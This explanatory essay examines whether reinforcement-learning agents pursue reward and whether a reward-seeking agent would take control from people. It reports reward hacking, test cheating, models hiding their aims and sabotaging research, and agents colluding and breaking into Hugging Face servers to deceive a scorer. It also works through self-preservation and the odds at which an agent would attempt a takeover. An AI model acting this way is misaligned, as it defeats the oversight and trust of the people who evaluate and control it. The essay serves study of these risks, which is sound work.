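The experiment shows that ordinary AI agents can cheat an automated judge without a universal prior or unlimited computing power. It doesn't show that they wanted a high score for its own sake, and evidently at least some of the agents that objected to the cheating weren't pursuing one. Cohen's warning applies only to machines that pursue reward even when their designers meant something else. AIXI pursues reward by definition, so studying it can't show whether training produces such machines.

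## Whether agents trained by reinforcement learning pursue reward

Unlike AIXI, a network trained by RL need not choose its actions by calculating how much reward they will bring. During training, a separate program uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, and the network may never receive the reward as an input. It can therefore earn a lot of reward while aiming at something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, and nobody could have told the difference from its training score.

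### How reward changes a network

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks most people in the field have misunderstood what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that trained agents will not, in general, care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. An agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward in its network.

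His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of RL algorithms that developers often use on language models. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the network's parameters θ after each action by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes that action more likely, and the reward determines only how far to move them.

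Suppose a robot has a single parameter θ and picks up a piece of rubbish with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% at θ = 0. The robot picks up the rubbish, and its trainer presses a button that gives it a reward of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with a learning rate of α = 1 the parameter rises to 0.5 and the probability of picking up rubbish rises to about 62%. The robot has learned nothing about the button. If it had pressed the button itself, the same rule would have made it more likely to do so again. As long as it never presses the button, the reward it could have got by doing so doesn't affect its updates.

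In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. In the robot, these are the computations for recognising rubbish, gripping it and taking it to the bin. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because few people would assume that an agent wants its cognition updated. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason to press it only if it already cares about such updates, and its training has mostly strengthened an interest in rubbish.

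A clever robot might even have a reason to leave the button alone. If it wants rubbish in the bin, it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and that the rubbish would stay on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. (His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its goals.)

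### Why selecting for reward may not produce a desire for it

RL textbooks contain theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is. It repeatedly passes the value of a highly rewarding situation back to the situations that lead to it, until the values in the table stop changing. Turner remarks that anyone who learned this way would end up crossing the world to take cocaine. But he thinks the conditions of these theorems don't hold for real agents, which cannot safely try everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about curious agents gives this view some support.

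Another objection is that training keeps whatever earns reward, so it must favour agents that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for reproduction without making it their main aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants red things would all earn the same reward, so training can't favour the first.

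Turner agrees with Cohen about AIXI itself. He says it would kill people and then secure its reward forever, unless its reward was something like a constant. He thinks this doesn't matter in practice, because he knows of no training process that produces AIXI in the limit.

He does expect intelligent RL agents to have weak, secondary desires for reward, like those many people have. He also allows that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since the tasks have reward in common. In 2022 he had not yet tried to analyse language models.

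### Planners, graders and models that have read about reward

Cohen replies that if an agent refines its idea of success by observing what earns reward, and then pursues success, it is deliberately maximising reward, whether or not it values reward for its own sake. He compares this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, which one can do without knowing why he wanted to go in.

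This reply is strongest for agents that keep learning from reward while they work, such as Cohen's imagined player of unfamiliar video games. But an agent could try hard to win every game because it likes winning, and still have no interest in altering the scoreboard. One critic of Cohen gives the example of a monk who understands where reward comes from and knows that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation. The monk refuses the narcotic because he also knows that it would change what he wants.

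The reply also works well for agents that plan explicitly. MuZero, which Byrnes expects powerful AI to resemble, learns to predict reward and searches for the actions with the highest predicted total. Designers of such agents make reward the target of the search. Turner's point about exploration still has some force, since a planner that has never seen anyone press the button may not predict any unusual reward from pressing it. But a planner that generalises well could work out what the button does without touching it, and Cohen's argument about the box and the camera starts from this possibility.

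Language models raise a different problem for Turner's original argument, which assumed that an agent forms its main values before it knows what reward is, much as children love their families long before they hear about the brain's reward system. A language model has read about reward, RL and misbehaving AI before its RL starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has withdrawn this part of the argument. He also worries that models have read that clever AIs always seek reward and may start to act that way. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce it spontaneously.

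His example of the red object also depends on red objects, goals and rewards staying together throughout training. Companies train models on many different tasks, which may have little in common except that something grades the result. Graders also make mistakes. Suppose the grader rewards the intended solution in 95 tasks out of 100, and in the other five rewards only something the designers didn't want. An agent that always does what the designers intended is rewarded on 95 tasks, while one that works out what the grader will accept is rewarded on all 100. Training strengthens whatever produced the five extra rewards.

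*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, an article by members of Højmark's team, hypothesizes that this tendency would be hard to remove from a capable model, because developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. Earning 100 doesn't show that the agent wants the reward itself, since an agent that wanted only the grader's approval would earn 100 too.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, defines the classic reward-seeker as a system that wants a high reward in the current episode, and argues that some similar motives are at least as plausible. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from Redwood Research, suggests that today's models mostly try to look as if they have performed well, and that a mix of motives seems to drive much of this behaviour.

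### What each side predicts

Turner and Cohen disagree most clearly about what an agent will do if it finds a way to raise its reward without doing its task. Turner expects the agent to keep doing the task, or pursuing whatever else it came to value in training. Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to take the reward if it can keep it. Predictions for agents with other motives differ, and also depend on whether the agent can fool the grader or change the reward directly.

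| What the agent has learned | If it can make bad work look good | If it can set its reward directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To care about the task | Does the work properly | Leaves the reward alone, or guards it to protect its goals |
| Habits that earned reward | Cheats in ways that resemble what worked in training | Does so only if one of its habits happens to fit |
| To appear successful | Cheats when honest work is harder | May see no point, if nobody would be impressed |
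| To pursue reward | Cheats if it expects to get away with it | Does so if it expects to keep the reward |

Researchers use "reward hacking" for both kinds of opportunity, which has confused the debate. Turner says that almost all the cases they have seen in practice are of the first kind, such as a model that writes the expected test results into a program instead of making the program work. He thinks these cases don't count against his thesis, which was about agents that want the reward signal itself.

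That is a fair reading of his 2022 definition, but the boundary isn't always clear. In one reported case, a model had to make a function run faster and instead changed the timer to always show zero. The timer could be counted as part of the task or as part of the machinery that produces the reward, like the camera in Cohen's example. Which of the two the model was trying to manipulate makes little practical difference to someone who depends on its work.

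### Cheating in training and in tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to hide its true aims. When they gave it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the research in 12% of cases.

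Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

This fits Turner's account of how reward works. The same cheating earned the same reward with either instruction but had very different effects on the model, presumably because the instruction changed how the model understood cheating. A model that only wanted reward would also have had no obvious reason to sabotage research. But a network that doesn't pursue reward may pursue something worse. The result also doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks vulnerable to it.

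METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

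The result depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR's tasks can measure |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The figures show that a capable model can cheat often enough to make a test of its abilities nearly useless. They reveal little about its motives, because a model that habitually looks for hidden answers would produce the same figures as one that wanted a high score. METR also thinks that task wording and surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

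METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so open, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it along with other misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

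The three investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed by the permitted method. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. The agents had already found another way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them deceive the scorer. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, this was also the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning.

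This is harder to explain as a habit. OpenAI had presumably never rewarded its agents for breaking into another company, and the agents seem to have formed the plan by reasoning about the scorer. They acted on a mistaken belief, since the scorer did not make the check they expected. The newsletter EHO Musings describes them as hacking "an imagined reward function".

But some of the agents' behaviour doesn't look like a simple pursuit of reward. Agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in certain cases, and agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so habit may explain part of the behaviour. The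 investigators did not examine how training had produced it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the text because there was so much of it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it wants. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating something it has read about AI, or seeking reward only as a means to something else. It can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

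Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to distinguish reward-seeking from learned habit. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A model that has merely learned a habit should keep to it whatever it believes the grader prefers.

To change these beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The first copy's documents describe the grader as rewarding list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, and OpenAI's leadership as preferring ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The grader and the leadership have to disagree because a model told only that the grader rewards comprehensions might use them because it inferred that everyone else liked them too.

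The researchers then had both copies write programs and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature, such as list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ and $D$ are the grader and the rival authority, and the subscript on each is the feature it prefers. The rate is how often that copy's programs have feature $f$. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of 0, and a model that followed the rival authority would have a negative gap.

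Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training progressed. The gaps stayed small when they set other authorities against one another, such as the user against the leadership. So the RL seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than more obedient in general.

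The same thing happened in a test where more was at stake than programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. At the late stage, whether the model behaved honestly depended far more than it had earlier on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. A developer who saw such a model keep its promises in a test could not assume that it would keep them elsewhere.

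The researchers checked their method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. The gap changed much less for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have taken to cheating less strongly. They also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured.

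This is better evidence than any of the incidents for the claim that RL can teach a model to aim at whatever it thinks earns reward. But Turner's definition requires the model to give up the task, and a model can choose the kind of loop the grader favours while still doing the task. One example in the study comes closer to meeting the definition. The researchers asked a late-stage model for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

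*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that the results don't show whether a model wants to please the grader for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from changing it. It also acknowledges that the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, since the team never broadly compared the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts.

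Turner has set a stricter standard for deciding that he was wrong. A model trained by ordinary RL would have to choose a higher reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task, and it would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. None of these results meets that standard. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested the second condition more directly. They trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this low rate in his favour, but the model did sometimes rewrite its reward function even though training had never rewarded it for doing so.

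## Whether a reward-seeking agent would take control from people

People can agree that an agent would set its own reward to the maximum if it found a way, and still disagree about what it would do to keep it there. Such an agent might have nothing further to gain. On one view, it would then behave like an addict with an endless supply, useless to its owners but no threat to anyone. On the other view, which Cohen defends, it would see anyone able to cut off its reward as a danger.

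### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered four idealised agents modelled on AIXI. The agents differ only in what they try to maximise and how they weight the future. Each has a "delusion box" between it and the rest of the world, and the agent can program the box to replace its observations with any others.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Whether it uses the box |
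| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | Total reward | Yes, to give itself the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged by its observations | Yes, if faking the evidence is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | Not consistently, because it learns nothing from its own inventions |

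The reward-seeker doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step without the box, it will start using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an agent that expects 0.5 per step, this is two-thirds. The goal-seeker may use the box at a much lower probability, because in this model each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If achieving the real goal takes 20 steps and faking the evidence takes 5, a probability of 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000, is enough.

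At this stage nothing can harm the agents, so they lose nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau then store each agent's program inside the world, where other things can read and rewrite it. For the reward-seeker, they consider a special case where only one other program can replace the original. That program, the "simpleton", repeats one action forever and sets the box to report a reward of 0.

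The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 at every step while its program is intact, and 0 at every step after something changes it. Its total reward is the number of steps it survives, so the best policy for a reward-seeking agent is the same as the best policy for an agent whose only goal is survival. The task the designers had in mind no longer affects the agent's behaviour.

The comparison with drug users is partly misleading because the special case lets the agent fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about everything else, so it can detect danger. The prediction-seeker is closer to an addict, because it has to replace all its observations to make them predictable and so can't detect threats.

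The result covers only an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to eventually behave the same way but do not prove it. The special case assumes that any change to the program ends the reward. If a repair left the agent with a different program that still received a reward of 1 at every step, a reward-seeker would have no reason to resist the repair.

An agent can want to survive without wanting to take over. Ring and Orseau mention that the goal-seeker might reach safety before using the box by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. They also describe how an agent that wants only to survive could become timid, and a timid agent might avoid a fight it could win. If an action leads to the agent's program being deleted for one step and then restored, the agent may eventually stop trying that action for good, even if the action later becomes harmless.

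Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best kind of agent to build, since it stays interested in the real world. But an agent that is curious about everything might want to experiment on people, and it too must survive to keep learning. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* prefers Hibbard's approach, in which the agent judges its model of the world instead of its observations. This approach requires an accurate model, but so does almost everything else an agent does.

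### Hutter's change of emphasis

Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI would probably avoid the equivalent of drugs because they would lead to an early death, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for a different view. His argument rules out only tampering that shortens the agent's life. If an agent could tamper with its reward and stay alive, the prospect of an early death would instead give it a reason to protect itself.

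He was less sure that AIXI would always want to live. He thought it would probably kill itself if its upbringing had taught it to expect maximal reward forever after death. He left open whether an agent can learn self-preservation or needs some of it built in.

In 2024 Marcus Hutter gave a keynote at the Australian AI Safety Forum, listed on his *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* as "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He reportedly conjectured that an agent that had taken over its own reward would still preserve itself and acquire resources, and invited PhD students to prove or disprove this. The question is therefore open even for AIXI, whose aims can be written as one equation.

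The opposite conjecture is that a sufficiently capable agent would reduce itself to a tiny loop that triggers its reward forever. The loop would need no thought and hardly any energy, so becoming one would be close to suicide. But the loop couldn't respond to a flood or a technician trying to dismantle it, so the agent would expect more reward if it left something capable to guard it. A small loop would still need some protection, though less than a data centre would, which may be better for people.

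An article on the forum LessWrong, *the aixi perspective on ai safety*, argues that it is hard to imagine AIXI as friendly because it pursues only its reward signal. That is true, but an agent indifferent to people would take control from them only if control were useful to it.

### Whether power helps with almost any goal

According to a general argument, control is useful to nearly every agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as its most prominent advocates. They argue that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, because the same things help with most goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after it has been destroyed, so it has a reason to preserve itself. Gaining resources, information and intelligence also helps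 with most goals, as does keeping one's options open. Most of these intermediate goals are forms of power.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and several colleagues published a theorem that makes part of this precise. According to the summary in *Institutional AI* (2026), the theorem shows that certain symmetries in an environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power.

For example, suppose a robot can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Its reward depends only on which state it ends in. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. The "off" state has the highest reward in 6 of these, and in the other 18 the robot does better by staying on. The symmetry is that staying on offers a copy of the single option available after switching off, plus two more.

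The theorem counts possible reward functions, so it doesn't predict what an agent with any particular one will do. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and they could give the "off" state the highest reward. "Power" here means access to more outcomes, which a robot can have without taking anything from anyone. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and Turner argued in 2022 that the textbook theorems on how RL reaches such policies rest on conditions that real training doesn't meet. That is a reason to be cautious about using his theorem to forecast what trained networks will do.

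Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that warnings of an existential catastrophe depend on a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither the leading informal argument nor the theorems establish it. In the robot example, the claim that an agent would usually benefit from a second battery is much weaker than the claim that it would usually benefit from disempowering humanity.

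Even the claim about survival is doubtful for agents in general. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's analysis of an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that the agent would be biased towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later, but that it had at most an even chance of making the choices that promote its own survival. One possible reason is that many desires, such as a desire for more trees, can be fulfilled without the agent being there.

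Gallow's result gives little reassurance about a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker's desires aren't random. If its rewards are positive, it has a reason to avoid death, as Martin and colleagues showed for AIXI. Its reason to gather resources is less direct than a paperclip maximiser's. A paperclip maximiser can always use more metal, but an agent that already gets the maximum reward at every step gains from resources only if they make it more likely to keep getting that reward.

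Conflict with people could begin when they try to correct the tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that must learn whether its task is to gather rocks or diamonds. The agent discovers that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and then avoiding correction. Its owners would want to restore the original function, and the agent would lose reward if they succeeded.

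Bengio and colleagues compare an RL agent to a grizzly bear that has been getting fish as a reward and realises it can simply take them. Like Cohen, they expect a clever agent to wait until it could tamper with its reward safely. They add that the prospect of tampering would give it reasons to preserve itself and acquire power even before then. In their view, developers couldn't prevent this by ending the rewards after training, because the trained agent would go on acting for the rewards it had learned to expect.

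In all these arguments, power is a means to something else. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI, the universal agent that predicts its own actions, may also seek power for its own sake. The paper reinterprets one term in the theory of Self-AIXI as empowerment, which is roughly how much control an agent's actions give it over what it will later observe. An agent that values empowerment prefers situations that give it more control, even before it knows how it will use that control. But the paper also says that Self-AIXI's policy converges to AIXI's, so any extra motive should matter mainly while the agent is still learning.

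### How the horizon changes the decision

How much an agent would risk for a safer reward depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose an agent has already tampered and receives a reward of 1 at every step. At each step there is a chance $h = 0.0001$ that it loses its reward forever, perhaps because people switch it off. If γ is its discount factor, sitting quietly is worth

$$V_{\text{quiet}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

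The agent can instead try to take control. If the attempt succeeds, the risk disappears and the agent's future is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it fails, the agent gets nothing. The attempt is therefore worth making if its probability of success is above

$$p^{*} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon in steps | Value of sitting quietly | Value of a successful takeover | Chance of success needed |
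| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 909 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 9,091 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The agent in the first row would risk 99 units of reward to gain one more, so it would need to be almost certain of winning. The agent in the last row could multiply its expected reward by about a hundred, so it would accept very poor odds. The change happens at around 10,000 steps, which is also how long the agent could expect to keep its reward by doing nothing.

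So the two pictures of a tampering agent may both be right, for agents with different horizons. This supports designs with short episodes, such as BoMAI. But a short horizon protects less if the agent is doing badly. An agent with γ = 0.99 that earns 0.7 per step without tampering values its future at about 69. If taking control would bring it a reward of 1 at every step, a 70% chance of success would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

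An agent that expects no reward from honest work gives up nothing by abandoning it, however short its horizon. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have expected almost no reward from honest work.

The risk of losing the reward matters as much as the horizon. If people announced a plan that gave the agent a 1% chance of being shut down at each step, even a tampering agent with γ = 0.99 would find a 51% chance of success worth taking. If people could credibly reduce the risk to one in a hundred million per step, the agent with the longest horizon in the table would need a 99% chance of success. To negotiate on this basis, people would have to give up almost all their ability to switch the agent off, which is much of the control they were trying to keep.

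### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, the agent must choose at once, but a real agent could wait for a better opportunity. For the agent in the last row, an immediate attempt with a 1% chance of success is worth 10,000. If its chance would rise to 50% after 10,000 steps, waiting is worth about 188,000, despite a 63% chance of losing its reward in the meantime. An agent willing to accept terrible odds might therefore behave well for a long time, as Bengio and colleagues expect.

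The model also assumes that the agent loses all its expected reward if it fails. If people didn't notice most failed attempts, and the agent kept 99% of its expected reward after a failure, the agent with γ = 0.99 would need only about a 50% chance of success. The agent might also have other options, such as hiding a copy of itself. If the copy removed most of the risk, the agent would have less to gain from a takeover, though hiding the copy would itself take some control from people.

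The table also omits the length of a step. A horizon of 100 steps lasts less than a second for some machines and several months for a machine that makes one decision a day. A tampering agent might be able to speed up its own steps. If it ran a thousand times faster while people reacted no more quickly, the risk per step would fall to one in ten million, and the agent in the last row would need a 91% chance of success instead of 1%. This supports the harmless addict view, but only for agents that discount reward by the step and not by the clock.

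The model covers only whether an agent would be willing to take control from people. Cohen has to argue separately that any agent could have even a 1% chance of defeating them. The model also assumes that the agent calculates with a fixed discount factor. AIXI-like agents do by definition, but a neural network may not adopt the one its developers used in training. A network that has learned to complete projects lasting weeks can plan over weeks, and nobody can infer its planning horizon from the training settings.

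People who study AIXI disagree about which rows of the table future machines will resemble. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that works on the theory, believes that long-horizon RL agents that keep learning will become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it says this claim needs more rigour. A commenter on its announcement sees little reason to expect this of agents trained by popular methods. Developers have settled on short episodes and a fairly secure reward channel, and the commenter thinks they have good reason to keep them, because what deserves a reward is easier to judge within a short episode. In the discussion of *the aixi perspective on ai safety*, a defender of the theory replies that AI companies want their systems to work on longer tasks and keep learning during them.

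## Whether research incentives make construction inevitable

Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) end their textbook on AIXI, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by asking, among other things, whether people will inevitably build superintelligent agents. If they will, it may seem pointless to argue about whether they should, because a ban would fail and a company that held back would only lose its place to a rival.

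People who think construction is inevitable usually argue along these lines:

1. A general reward maximiser would bring enormous gains to whoever controlled it.
2. Many groups are able to try to build one.
3. Each group fears that another will get there first.
4. Researchers enjoy making machines more capable, and they earn jobs and reputations by doing so.
5. Therefore some group will build one, whatever the others decide.

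### How strong the incentives are

Investors seem to accept the first premise. Genewein and colleagues report that investment in computing hardware for AI has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade. In the same period, human-level AI went from far-fetched speculation to a goal many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach within ten years.

They also describe how automation can create demand for more automation. When machines do most of a job cheaply, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest of the work, so employers have more reason to automate those too. In computer security, cheaper AI for attackers pushes defenders to buy more of it, and vice versa. The pressure to automate therefore comes from customers as well as from competing developers.

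Legg argued in 2008 that there were several possible routes to a very intelligent machine, including scaling AIXI down to something practical, simulating a brain and running artificial evolution on a large scale. He claimed only that it wasn't obvious they would all fail. Having several routes supports the second premise, because closing one would leave the others open. He was sure, however, that once someone had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a much larger and more powerful machine would soon follow.

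Leike makes the same point by asking, "why not build even smarter machines?", but he also suggests a reason not to. Machines far smarter than humans would steer the course of history, and people might have no more say in it than chimpanzees have today. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously has a reason to stop, so the incentive to continue depends partly on what people believe about the danger.

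The fourth premise describes the present better than the past. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. After repeated failures, funding agencies cut their budgets, and ambitious researchers learned to present their work as practical and narrow. In 2008 Legg still described superintelligent machines as almost taboo among researchers, and Leike recalls that serious researchers avoided work on human-level AI for decades, which left the subject mostly to cranks.

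A profession can discourage a line of research for a long time by making it embarrassing. This offers only a little hope to people who want to discourage it again. The old stigma came from disappointment, not fear, and it faded as the machines improved, whereas a new one would have to last even as the research succeeded.

### What "inevitable" can mean

People who say that someone will build a general reward maximiser may mean that it will happen eventually, that it will happen soon, or that their own decision to take part makes no difference. These claims need different evidence and justify different decisions.

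Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the best-known version of the claim that construction will happen eventually. It holds that people will in time obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture therefore doesn't apply if civilisation collapses or governments permanently shut down research. Otherwise it is plausible, because people would have many chances over a very long future to try anything that works.

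But the conjecture gives no date and concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. If a predictor or a myopic agent could supply the same medicines and theories, people could obtain those capabilities without running a general reward maximiser. People can also choose not to make something they know how to make. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that a determined laboratory could attempt to clone a person, but there is no confirmed case of anyone doing so.

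Someone who believes only that construction will happen eventually has good reason to work on safe designs and to expect that any ban will need enforcement for as long as it is meant to last. But that belief implies nothing about the next ten years. A fifty-year delay would spare two generations the risk and give researchers time to find out whether Cohen's argument about reward is right.

The forecast that such an agent will be built soon has more practical consequences. If a dangerous agent is five years away, a safety programme that needs thirty years will be too late, and an imperfect safeguard that is ready in three may be more useful. But how soon the agent is built depends on how hard people try. A company that persuades investors that the agent is close will raise more money to build it, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. The forecast alone therefore can't show that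 nobody could slow the work down.

The claim that abstaining changes nothing is the hardest to support, and it is the one that would excuse an individual or a company for taking part. Suppose five companies contribute equally to progress and together need ten more years to build such an agent. If one stops and nobody replaces it, the other four need 12.5 years. If its staff and investors all move to its rivals, the rivals still need ten. The real delay is probably somewhere in between, and even a few months could matter if researchers used the time well.

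Such claims can go almost unnoticed in an argument. One contributor to the online discussion *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* criticises the Singularity Institute, which hoped to design an AI that was provably friendly to people. The contributor would prefer a 40% chance of a method that promises 40% safety to a 10% chance of complete safety, which works out to 16% against 10%. The comparison leaves out the option of nobody building the machine, because the contributor assumes that others will still develop projects such as OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI. If restraint had even a 20% chance of lasting until a safe design was ready, it would be safer than either option.

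A careful developer may say that it has to be at the frontier because its presence makes the outcome safer, but it can't consistently add that its absence would make no difference. If its participation influences how other developers behave, its departure may too.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the third premise, that each group fears being beaten, mathematically. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

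A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e = 0$, teams don't care which of them succeeds, and when $e = 1$, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival that is equally safe is worth $s \times e$, so the team gains $\varepsilon s e/\mu$. But it would have won with probability $1/n$ anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

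$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%.

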